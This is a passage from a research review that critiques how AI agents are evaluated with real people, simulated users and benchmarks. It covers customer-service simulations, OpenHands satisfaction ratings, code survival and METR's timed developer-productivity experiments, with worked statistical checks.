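| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The 11-point gap between the two American groups was statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 points, but that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were not significant.

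The study can't show that dialect itself caused the gap, because race and dialect varied together among its participants. The researchers kept only White participants who reported mostly using Standard American English and Black participants who reported mostly using African American Vernacular English, and excluded anyone who reported a mixture. The two groups wrote messages of almost the same length and were about equally polite. The clearest difference was that the agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of conversations with Black participants and 25.2% with White participants.

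Whatever the cause, the standard benchmark would not have shown the difference between the two American groups, because a single simulated customer gives only one success rate. That rate is close to one group's and 11 percentage points too high for the other's.

### Calibration error and the hardest tasks

Calibration error tests whether simulated customers predict the agent's success at each level of difficulty. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks into six levels, from those the agent never completed with simulated customers to those it always completed. The formula is

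calibration error = Σ *wᵢ* × |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

where *hᵢ* is the success rate with people at level *i*, *sᵢ* is the rate with simulated customers, and *wᵢ* is the share of human conversations at that level. An error of 0 would mean that the two rates were equal at every level.

Calibration error can reveal errors that cancel out in an average. The researchers chose three tasks from each level, so the average success rate with simulated customers was exactly 50%. The average with speakers of Standard American English was almost the same, at 50.6%, but the calibration error for them was still 11.7 points because simulated customers made some tasks look too hard and others too easy.

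For all American participants, the error was 15.1 points. The agent never completed the hardest tasks with simulated customers, but it completed them in 30.8% of conversations with people. On tasks it completed 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulations underestimate agents' performance on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderate ones.

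The first half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the five runs used to sort the tasks also produced the simulated success rates. The published figures confirm this, since the reported error of 25.9 points for the two levels is exactly the average of 30.8 − 0 and 60 − 39.0.

Five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty well. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five. The lowest level therefore contains some tasks that the agent failed partly by chance. Because of regression to the mean, the agent would do better on those tasks in new runs, even with the same simulated customer.

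If the true success rates of all the tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a task with *k* successes in five runs has an expected true rate of (*k* + 1)/7. For the hardest tasks this is 14% instead of 0%, which shrinks the gap between people and simulated customers from 31 points to 17. For the moderate tasks it is 57% instead of 60%, which shrinks the gap only from 21 points to 18. Regression to the mean could therefore explain almost half of the gap on the hardest tasks but very little of the gap on the moderate ones. But with only three tasks per level, either gap could depend on a single unusual task.

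When the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite and ran everything again, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. They took this as a sign that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. But by the same calculation, which assumes evenly spread success rates, about 11 tasks would have moved if they had repeated the runs without changing anything.

Chance also affects the comparison between groups, because a group of 40 people provides only about 27 conversations per level. With so few, even a perfect simulated customer would show a calibration error of about 5 points. The difference in success rates between the two dialect groups doesn't depend on the simulated results, so none of this affects it.

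Using separate runs to sort the tasks and to measure success would have avoided the problem. Zhou and colleagues reduced it by sorting tasks by the average result across all their simulated customers, so chance failures with one model had little influence. They also calculated the calibration error between different groups of participants, which was 8.1 points, compared with 9.6 for GPT-4o and 8.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These two models predicted the agent's success with people nearly as well as other people did, though the comparison slightly favors the models because averaging each one over three runs reduced its noise.

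The models that behaved most like people did not always predict success best. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower than GPT-5.1 on the overall index (61.9 against 73.5) but predicted success better; GPT-5.1's calibration error was 17.2 points. A developer who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed may be better off simulating customers with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### The case for simulated customers

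Both studies with people tested only one agent, so they can show that simulated customers give the wrong success rate, but not that simulated customers rank agents incorrectly. If every agent scored 10 points too high, a developer could still pick the best one.

*SimulatorArena* comes closer to testing whether simulated users rank systems in the same order as people do, though it used plain chatbots instead of agents. Its 107 participants used nine chatbots to solve mathematics problems or write documents, and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users and rated the conversations. With basic instructions, the rank correlation between its ratings and people's was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. When it also received a profile of each user, with details such as how long their messages were and how they gave feedback, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70.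 A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5.33 to $6.50 for one with a person.

The study also shows that one person's rating is a poor predictor of another's. Among 186 pairs of people who had written about the same topic with the same chatbot, 78.5% gave different ratings, and 41.9% differed by more than one point. It is unreasonable to expect a simulated user to match a particular person's rating when another person usually doesn't.

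The correlations somewhat overstate how well the simulated users can choose a chatbot. The researchers calculated them across 27 groups, dividing each chatbot's conversations by problem difficulty or document type. If both people and simulated users gave lower ratings on hard problems, that alone would raise the correlation. The researchers also took the profiles from the same conversations whose ratings they wanted to predict, and a company testing a new product has no such conversations yet.

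Close competitors are hard to tell apart here too. When the best simulated user rated 18 chatbots on document writing, 17 of them scored between 8.82 and 9.10, which is too close for a developer to choose one by score. People also gave most of the original chatbots similar ratings, so the close scores may be accurate.

Google Research tested whether simulated customers lose patience when they should. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes more than 4,000 conversations in which people shopped for clothes. The researchers randomly gave each participant either a helpful agent or one built to misunderstand requests and return poor search results, without saying which. Afterward, participants reported how satisfied or frustrated they had been at each turn.

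A simulated shopper that had only written instructions stayed polite and patient with the bad agent. Two others used real conversations, one by looking up similar examples at each turn and the other through training. Those conversations all involved the good agent, yet both simulators expressed more frustration and rejected more suggestions with the bad one. This is good evidence that real conversations can teach a simulated customer how people react as well as how they write. It fits with ChatBench, where training on real conversations made a simulated user more accurate.

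A program trained to spot simulated conversations still identified nearly all of those in Meshi and Goldman's test, partly by their flawless grammar. For testing an agent, the flawless grammar matters less than the simulated customers' patience, because an agent that can handle perfect spelling will usually handle a typing error too. If an agent has dealt only with patient customers, it may never have had to recover from its own mistake.

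Comparisons between people and simulated users are harder to interpret when different raters judge each group. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) collected 2,124 conversations with people and 1,856 with simulated users about travel, recipes, gifts and learning new skills. The people rated their own conversations, while outside annotators rated the simulated ones, so any difference in satisfaction could come from the raters instead of the users. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) used a more controlled design for shopping assistants. Forty participants completed two tasks each, and a simulated "twin" of each participant then did the same tasks and filled in the same questionnaire. Researchers can therefore compare each person with their own twin instead of relying on group averages, which might agree by coincidence.

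Zhou and colleagues propose that developers use simulated customers to compare many agents, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard ones. Developers would report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions stayed the same. This keeps most of the savings, since developers can use the simulated tests to discard weak agents before paying participants.

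The smaller set would have to include at least two agents to test the ranking. Developers should also avoid picking the tasks on which an agent scored lowest with simulated customers and comparing its results with people against those same scores. Regression to the mean would then make the agent look better with people even if only chance had changed.

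## Coding agents rated by the people who use them

People who use a coding agent for their own work have a real stake in the result and can discard bad code, unlike the people who tested the customer-service agents by acting out somebody else's problem. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, collected ratings from people using coding agents for their own work while varying the agent they used. Users rated Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 higher than OpenAI's GPT-5, although GPT-5 scored higher on six of seven benchmarks. The finding that users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 is fairly well supported, but the study's claims about narrower confidence intervals and a negative correlation between benchmarks and ratings are not.

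### A rating after each stretch of work

OpenHands is an open-source agent that edits files, runs commands and tests programs. A language model decides each step, and the surrounding software, or scaffolding, gives the model its tools, manages its memory and shows the user what the model is doing. The study, first posted in 2025, covers more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 people who had agreed to have their data collected. Some of the researchers work for the company behind OpenHands. Most users were fixing bugs or writing new programs, and the median session had 10 user messages.

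The researchers ran A/B tests, which are randomized experiments with two versions of a product. One test compared the language models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, and a second compared Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. A third showed some users the agent's plan. The last varied whether the agent took 80 or 120 steps before condensing its memory of the session.

Each time the agent finished a command and stopped, the chat window prompted the user to rate it from one to five stars. If a session had more than one rating, the researchers averaged them. Only 1,747 sessions, about 5%, received a rating, and the average was 4.07 stars.

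### Predicting the missing ratings

Chen and colleagues developed a method called PULSE to learn something from the other 95%. They first trained a model on the rated sessions to predict the star rating from 15 features. GPT-5-mini read the user's messages and labelled some of these features, such as the user's mood and signs that the agent had misunderstood the request or left work unfinished. A program counted the messages and recorded whether the session included certain commands, such as those that save code to a project's history (a commit) or publish it to a shared copy (a push). The researchers also asked AI judges to read whole sessions and guess how satisfied the user was, but the judges did worse than the models trained on the features.

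If the researchers had simply treated the predictions as ratings, any bias in the model would have gone straight into the result. They used a technique from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) to correct it. For each version of the agent, the estimated average rating is

estimate = *Y* + *λ* × (*F*ᵤ − *F*ᵣ)

where *Y* is the average of the real ratings, *F*ᵤ is the average prediction for unrated sessions, and *F*ᵣ is the average prediction for rated sessions. The number *λ* sets how much weight the predictions get. At 0, the formula ignores them.

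Suppose 100 people rate one version and give it 4.10 stars on average. The model predicts an average of 4.00 for those same sessions and 3.90 for 2,000 unrated ones, which suggests that the unrated sessions went slightly worse. With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 4.10 + (3.90 − 4.00), or 4.00 stars, and with *λ* = 0.5 it is 4.05. If the model's predictions were all half a star too low, both of its averages would fall by half a star and the estimate wouldn't change.

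The formula also reduces noise. If the 100 rated sessions happen to include many easy tasks, their real ratings will be too high, but the predictions for them will be high too, and the formula subtracts part of the excess. The effect of a change to the agent is the difference between the estimates for the two versions.

### The 40% narrowing

Chen and colleagues report that PULSE made the confidence intervals 39.5% narrower on average than those of an ordinary A/B test. Without predictions, a company would need about 2.7 times as many ratings to get intervals that narrow.

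The size of the gain should depend on how well the predictions match real ratings. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a formula for the variance at the best choice of *λ*. Its square root gives the width of the new interval relative to the old one:

relative width = √(1 − *ρ*² × *N* / (*n* + *N*))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between predictions and ratings, *n* is the number of rated sessions and *N* is the number of unrated ones. The best OpenHands model, a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees), had a correlation of 0.29. With 20 unrated sessions for each rated one, the relative width is √(1 − 0.29² × 20/21), or 0.96, so the intervals should have become about 4% narrower. Narrowing them by 40% would require a correlation of about 0.82.

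The next table compares this calculation with the reported results for three kinds of model.

| Prediction model | Correlation with ratings | Expected narrowing | Reported narrowing, average | Reported range over four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.24 | 2.8% | 4.0% | 2.8% to 5.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.27 | 3.5% | 19.0% | 1.0% to 50.9% |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 4.1% | 39.5% | 5.5% to 65% |

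The three models predict ratings about equally well, so they should have narrowed the intervals by about the same amount. Chen and colleagues explain the differences between tests by how well the model fits the sessions in each one. But in the comparison of the two Claude models, the random forest narrowed the interval by 61.5%, which would require a correlation of about 0.95 between predicted and actual ratings. That is hard to believe, because its overall correlation is 0.29.

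A likelier explanation is that the random forest was predicting ratings it had already seen in training. Random forests can nearly memorise their training data, but logistic regression cannot, because it only gives each feature a weight. Predictions of memorised ratings look almost perfect, so the formula produces an interval that is too narrow. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2025), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, found that intervals calculated this way could contain the true value as little as 44.5% of the time.

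The standard remedy is to train the model on some of the ratings, predict the rest, and repeat with different splits until every rating has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) develops a version that keeps the intervals valid. The OpenHands researchers used such splits to measure their models' accuracy, but the pattern in the table suggests that they didn't use them to compute the intervals.

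Even when researchers use the method correctly, they have to estimate *λ* from the ratings, which adds some noise. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that with few ratings and a weak correlation, this noise can cancel the gain. An extra 4% is worth having if the predictions are nearly free, but it is equivalent to only about 9% more ratings.

### Which changes users noticed

The table gives the estimated change in satisfaction, which the paper expresses as a percentage, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

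| Change to the agent | Ordinary A/B test | PULSE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9 (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0 (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5 (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9 (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| Hidden plan to visible plan | +5.3 (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1 (1.4 to 4.9) |
| Memory setting | +3.2 (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8 (−1.6 to 13.2) |

With PULSE, three of the four changes are statistically significant. If PULSE actually narrows the confidence intervals by about 4%, only the preference for Claude Sonnet 4 over GPT-5 remains significant, and it was already significant in the ordinary test. Users may well have liked the newer Claude model and the visible plan, but the ratings don't establish that they did.

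Chen and colleagues' summary says that changing the model moved satisfaction by 6% to 8% and changing the scaffolding moved it by less than 3%, but their detailed estimates are 5.0% and 6.9% for the models and 3.1% and 5.8% for the scaffolding. The interval for the memory setting runs up to 13%, so this change could have mattered more to users than the choice between Claude and GPT-5. Although the difference was not significant, an interval that wide doesn't rule out considerable harm, so the result can't support the researchers' suggestion that developers can save money on memory without making users less happy.

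Users' behaviour may help explain why they liked GPT-5 less than Claude Sonnet 4. They sent GPT-5 an average of 13.5 messages per session and Claude 19.2, and they published code in 45% of GPT-5 sessions and 61% of Claude sessions. The researchers think people gave up sooner with GPT-5. Price is an unlikely reason, since the average conversation cost $2.97 with GPT-5 and $3.05 with Claude.

GPT-5-mini checked users' messages and found signs of a misunderstanding in 18% of GPT-5's sessions and 28% of Claude's, and signs of unfinished work in 35% and 46%. These results seem to favour GPT-5, but someone who leaves early has less time to complain. Message counts are ambiguous too, because a short session may mean that the agent failed or that it got the job done at once. People who could see the agent's plan also sent fewer messages than the others (13.2 compared with 19.2, a difference that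 could be due to chance), and they gave somewhat higher ratings.

### Ratings and benchmarks by type of task

To compare ratings with benchmarks, the researchers sorted sessions into seven types of task and matched each type with a benchmark. One benchmark was SWE-bench, in which an agent must fix reported problems in real open-source projects and pass each project's tests. Users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of the seven types. The table shows GPT-5's lead over Claude for those four, so a negative number means Claude was ahead.

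| Type of task | GPT-5's lead in users' ratings (%) | GPT-5's lead on the benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9 | 19.0 |
| Research | −7.8 | 14.6 |
| Fixing vaguely described problems | −6.1 | 15.8 |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6 | −0.8 |

Of the four, code from scratch has both GPT-5's largest lead on the benchmark and its largest deficit with users. The benchmark gives the agent a complete specification and runs tests at the end. A person who asks for a new program often works out what they want as they go, and the tests don't measure how pleasant or tiring that process is.

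However, no single row is strong evidence. The margin of error for all the sessions together is about 6 points. If the ratings were spread evenly over seven types, each type's margin would be √7 times as wide, or about 16 points. Some groups had as few as 35 ratings. Only the gap for code from scratch is larger than 16 points.

Chen and colleagues also describe an "anti-correlation" between benchmarks and ratings for these two models across the seven types. The paper gives the correlation as −0.11 in the text and −0.18 in the table, but calculating it from the table's own figures gives about +0.30. One of the figures may be misprinted, or the paper's calculation may be wrong.

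The sign of the correlation depends on one type of task, repairing failed automated builds (continuous integration). Without it, the correlation is about −0.35. Seven data points are too few to determine the sign. A correlation of −0.18 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.82 to 0.66, and one of +0.30 would have an interval from about −0.6 to 0.86. For the comparison between the two Claude models, the researchers report a correlation of 0.66, and its interval is about −0.2 to 0.94. The intervals overlap so much that benchmarks could have tracked ratings equally well in both comparisons.

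The overall preference for Claude doesn't depend on any of this, because a correlation ignores averages. Users could have preferred Claude for every type of task and the correlation could still have been a perfect 1, as long as their preference shrank steadily as GPT-5's benchmark lead grew. The best evidence that users and benchmarks disagree is therefore the 7.5% difference in Claude's favor across all sessions, when GPT-5 led on six benchmarks. Both are 2025 models that their makers have since replaced, so the result doesn't show which agent to choose now. It does show that a developer who chose the higher-scoring model for OpenHands would have chosen the one its users liked less.

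### Who leaves a rating

Users rated only one session in 20, so the raters could easily differ from everyone else. Chen and colleagues compared rated and unrated sessions and found small or negligible differences on every feature except the number of messages. In a random pair of one rated and one unrated session, the rated one has more messages about 66% of the time (counting ties as half). The ratings therefore come disproportionately from people who worked with the agent for longer.

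PULSE can't correct for this because it assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. Its predictions can adjust for features the model has learned to use, such as the number of messages, but not for anything else that kept people from giving a rating. A session that someone quit in disgust after two messages may have much the same features as one where someone got a quick answer and left happy.

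Random assignment largely cancels out a selection effect that is the same for both versions of the agent, but not one that arises because the agent itself changes who rates. Suppose two agents each satisfy half of their users. With the first, 8% of satisfied users and 2% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating, so 80% of its ratings come from satisfied users. The second drives dissatisfied users away faster, so only 1% of them leave a rating, while satisfied users still rate at 8%. Satisfied users then give 89% of its ratings, and it appears to be 9 points better. If GPT-5's users did give up sooner, this would have made GPT-5 look better than it was, and the real preference for Claude could be larger than the study found.

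### What the stars measure

A rating could honestly reflect a user's satisfaction but be a poor measure of the code. In the OpenHands data, ratings correlated only weakly (about 0.1) with whether people saved or published their code. Part of the reason is that some sessions produce no code to publish, such as when someone asks how a program works. People also publish mediocre code that they plan to finish later. And they rate the agent as soon as it stops, before they have had much chance to find bugs.

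Members of the same team later called user ratings "subjective and noisy" in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), citing surface impressions, accidental clicks and bugs discovered after the rating. These are good reasons not to use star ratings to measure correctness, but satisfaction depends partly on surface impressions.

Other research on coding agents has measured satisfaction with simulated users, which raises the same difficulty as in customer service. In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a second agent to OpenHands that keeps track of what a user wants and prefers. Simulated users rated this version 3.62 out of 5, compared with 2.57 for the ordinary agent. Seventeen professional developers also used it in their own work for three weeks and accepted at least part of 86% of its 174 suggestions. That is encouraging,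 but the developers didn't rate a version without the second agent, so the study can't confirm the difference that the simulated users reported. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *PersonaCodeBench*, noting that a separate study is needed to find out whether people would be satisfied. Their simulated users reveal additional requirements as the work goes on, and the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, satisfied both the original tests and the added requirements in 48% of tasks.

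### Code that people keep

Wang and colleagues replaced star ratings with evidence of what users do with the code. They defined code survival as the share of an agent's lines that remain in the final version when the project accepts the change. If an agent writes 200 lines and 150 remain, survival is 75%. This measure takes no effort from the user, but the researchers could calculate it for only 4% of about 152,000 stretches of work, since much of what agents do never becomes part of an accepted change.

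The researchers then tested whether success on benchmarks resembles success in real use. They trained a small model, called a critic, to score work from its record, and measured how often it scored successful work above unsuccessful work. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With code survival as the measure of success, a critic trained only on benchmark tasks was right 45% of the time. The best critic trained on real sessions reached 69%.

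The researchers conclude that passing tests and producing code that people keep are different things. But the critic trained on benchmark tasks also did poorly on benchmarks. On SWE-bench problems that only some of eight attempts solved, it picked a correct attempt 45.6% of the time, while a random choice would have been correct 57.9% of the time. A critic that poor would probably have failed on real sessions even if the two kinds of success were identical. The result is better evidence that real sessions are useful training data than that benchmarks measure the wrong thing.

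*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public collection of such sessions, with almost 18,000 from more than 700 open-source projects whose developers had installed a logging tool. In the September 2026 data, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in a commit. Developers deleted most of the rest, and the agents rewrote some of it.

The figure in the April release was 44.3%. Agents' code may have become more useful over the summer, but some of the increase could come from differences in which developers and agents were included. The number of projects more than tripled, and the share of sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%.

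Corrections are a normal part of working with coding agents. Users interrupted Claude Code or pushed back on 50.2% of their prompts, but an AI judge gave 87.5% of all sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. A developer who says "use the other function" may be annoyed or may only be giving direction. Counting corrections as failures would therefore make agents look much worse than their users find them.

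The sample probably also overstates the agents' success because the logging tool saves a session only if the developer commits something. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average success score would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 if abandoned sessions were included, made up 20% of the total and scored zero. Developers who install a new tool and publish their sessions are likely to be keener on agents than most developers, and 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the tool.

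High code survival isn't always a good sign either. In vibe-coding sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, developers kept 65.0% of its lines, compared with 55.9% when people and agents wrote the code together. But a security scanner found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the vibe-coded work and 0.15 in the shared work. The extra lines may have survived because nobody looked at them closely. Like star ratings, code survival therefore overrates an agent when the user hasn't noticed problems in its work.

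Code survival after a commit is even harder to interpret. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows that measured survival depends on the tracking method, the period and the code used for comparison. In one project, people later modified 17.2% of the lines that agents had written under human supervision and 93.2% of the lines that people had written. In another, the figures were 73.3%, based on only 30 lines, and 1.3%. Customers can therefore learn very little from a single survival rate that a company quotes without comparable human code from the same project.

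Randomized comparisons avoid much of this trouble because both versions of an agent are tested across the same mix of projects and user habits. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes an A/B test at Google between its standard Gemini model and a version adapted to the company's software. Engineers with the adapted version submitted 11% to 14% more code changes made with the agent, and the code they accepted had a 16.8% higher survival rate. Code could survive more often because it is more convincing rather than better, so the company would also want to count bugs found later.

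GitHub found that a randomized test on real users can miss faults that people notice immediately. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how the company tested 14 candidate models for its coding assistant in four rounds of A/B experiments. In the second round, benchmark scores matched those of the existing system and the measurements from users showed no problem, but internal testers complained that the assistant made suggestions too often, put code in the wrong place and duplicated existing lines. The developers turned these complaints into a new automated benchmark and used it to filter later candidates before any user saw them.

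## Software developers timed with and without AI tools

Star ratings and the share of code that survives don't measure whether a coding agent saved its user time. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised experiment on this in 2025 and found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down, although the developers believed they had worked faster. That result is out of date because the models involved are several generations old. A second experiment with newer tools suggested a speed-up, but by then many developers refused to work without AI, and METR considers these figures unreliable.

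### The 2025 experiment

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a program that split "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into several sentences, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task.

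Developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or changes submitted. Both can rise without more work getting done, for example if AI writes longer code or people split their changes into smaller pieces.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including any time spent revising the code after another developer had reviewed it. METR paid them $150 an hour.

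The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, and METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the coin flip had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The researchers used the developers' forecasts of how long each task would take to correct for this.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and checking and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time. The AI also lacked information that the developers had never written down, such as why a particular line had to stay for compatibility with older software.

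Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including how well the developers knew their projects and how large those projects were. They warn that the experiment was too small to confirm any of the five. Beginners, or people starting a new program, might have saved time with the same tools.

### What the developers believed

A task that would have taken the developers an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it. Before the experiment, they had forecast that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterward they still estimated that it had shortened them by 20%, which would have cut the hour to 48 minutes. Outside experts were further off. The 34 economists predicted a 39% reduction, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

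The developers' forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, so they were not generally bad at judging time. But nobody does the same task twice, so a developer never sees how long a task would have taken under the other condition.

Each developer also had too few tasks to notice the slowdown, completing about 15, or seven to eight per condition. If the standard deviation of task times is 70% of their average, the difference between two averages of eight tasks has a standard error of 0.7 × √(2/8), or 35%, which would easily hide a 19% slowdown. This may explain why the developers' estimate barely changed from their forecast, though not why the forecast was so optimistic. Some developers said the work took less effort with AI, which may have made it feel faster.

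If METR had only surveyed the developers, it would have reported a 20% speed-up, and adding participants would have narrowed the confidence interval around the wrong number. Users are the best source on whether they like a coding agent, which is what star ratings measure. But to estimate time saved, they have to compare how long the work took with how long it would have taken without the agent, which they never observed.

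### How a high benchmark score can go with slower work

The slowdown surprised METR partly because the best models of the time could independently solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the SWE-bench benchmark whose tasks software engineers had checked.

The two results are compatible, because the benchmark counts solved tasks and the experiment measured time. Suppose a task takes a developer *T* minutes alone, and the developer always tries the agent first, spending *c* minutes on prompting, waiting and checking. With probability *p* the agent's code is usable after *r* minutes of repairs. Otherwise the developer starts again. The average time is

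*c* + *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *T*

An agent saves time on average only if *c*, the time spent prompting, waiting and checking, is less than *p* × (*T* − *r*), where *p* is the agent's success rate, *T* is the time the task takes without it, and *r* is the time spent repairing a successful attempt. For a 60-minute task with 20 minutes of repairs, an agent that succeeds half the time saves time only if *c* is less than 20 minutes. At a success rate of 90%, the limit rises to 36 minutes. An agent with a higher success rate is therefore more likely to save time, but the benchmark measures only *p*, and the result depends on its criteria for a solved task.

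### Code that passes the tests but isn't acceptable

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested whether code that passes tests like SWE-bench's is usable. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in the experiment, and its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none that the projects could have accepted without changes.

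Only four of those 15 attempts passed the tests, and none of the four was acceptable. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the main function wrong even though it passed. With only four cases, this result is compatible with a true rate of acceptable results of up to 60%, so it was only a first indication.

The reviewers estimated that fixing the code would take 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes for the attempts that had passed the tests. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours per task, which suggests that even flawed code from an agent gives a useful head start. But the reviewers could compare each attempt with the finished human solution, and a developer working without it must first find out what is wrong.

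METR (2026) ran a larger comparison in March, using four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 code changes by five models from 2024 and 2025 without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. On average, the models' success rate on the tasks was 35 percentage points lower when measured by whether the maintainers would have accepted the code than by whether it passed the tests.

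Some of that gap reflects strict or inconsistent reviewing. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates by 0.68, which reduced the gap to 24 points. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment.

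METR's calculations leave out the uncertainty in the 68% figure. With 47 changes, its confidence interval is about 55% to 81%, and using those limits in the same calculation gives gaps of 16 and 30 points. So the tests overstated how often the code was acceptable, but the size of the error is less certain than the published margin suggests.

Some of the rejected code failed to fix the problem or broke something else, and some was just badly written. GPT-5's code had more quality problems than code from Anthropic's models, which may be one reason OpenHands users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5. METR also found signs that acceptance was improving more slowly than test results, but the difference was not statistically significant and shrank when METR included only the leading model at each date.

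One disadvantage for the agents was that they had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects better instructions or feedback could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be smaller for current models.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench were so specific that correct fixes could fail. As OpenAI explains in a later analysis, developers write such tests to check one particular change, so the tests may not allow other solutions. This problem seems less common in the checked version. METR's maintainers reviewed a sample of failed code for 27 tasks and found an acceptable solution for only one.

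### The second experiment

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a new experiment that METR started in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed a total of more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. In the table, a negative number means tasks took less time with AI.

| Group | Pay per hour | Change in task time | 95% confidence interval |
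|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 16 developers | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates are consistent with AI making no difference. But the change from the first experiment to the returning developers' result is larger than would easily arise by chance. If these two results are treated as independent, the ratio of task time with AI to task time without it fell by 31%, with an interval of roughly 5% to 50%. The comparison is imperfect because six of the original developers did not return.

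METR nevertheless calls its estimate "likely a bad proxy" for AI's real effect on these developers, mainly because of selection effects. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay probably made this worse. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

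If developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most, an experiment can miss most of the speed-up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI shortens seven of them by 5% and the other three by 60%. Across all ten, AI saves 21.5% of the time. If the developer submits only the first seven, the experiment measures a saving of 5%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

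METR therefore believes that the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. This assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, which the first experiment gives reason to doubt. However, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So their expectations were somewhat informative, and the tasks they held back may have had even larger gains.

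Timing had also become harder because some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy and struggled to say how long each task had taken. Someone running two agents at once might finish two tasks in an hour even if each took the full hour, and timing the tasks individually would not show that gain. Some developers also did not finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the longest ones, work without AI would look faster than it was.

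### A fixed task and two models

Studies can avoid the refusals by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an existing AI model.

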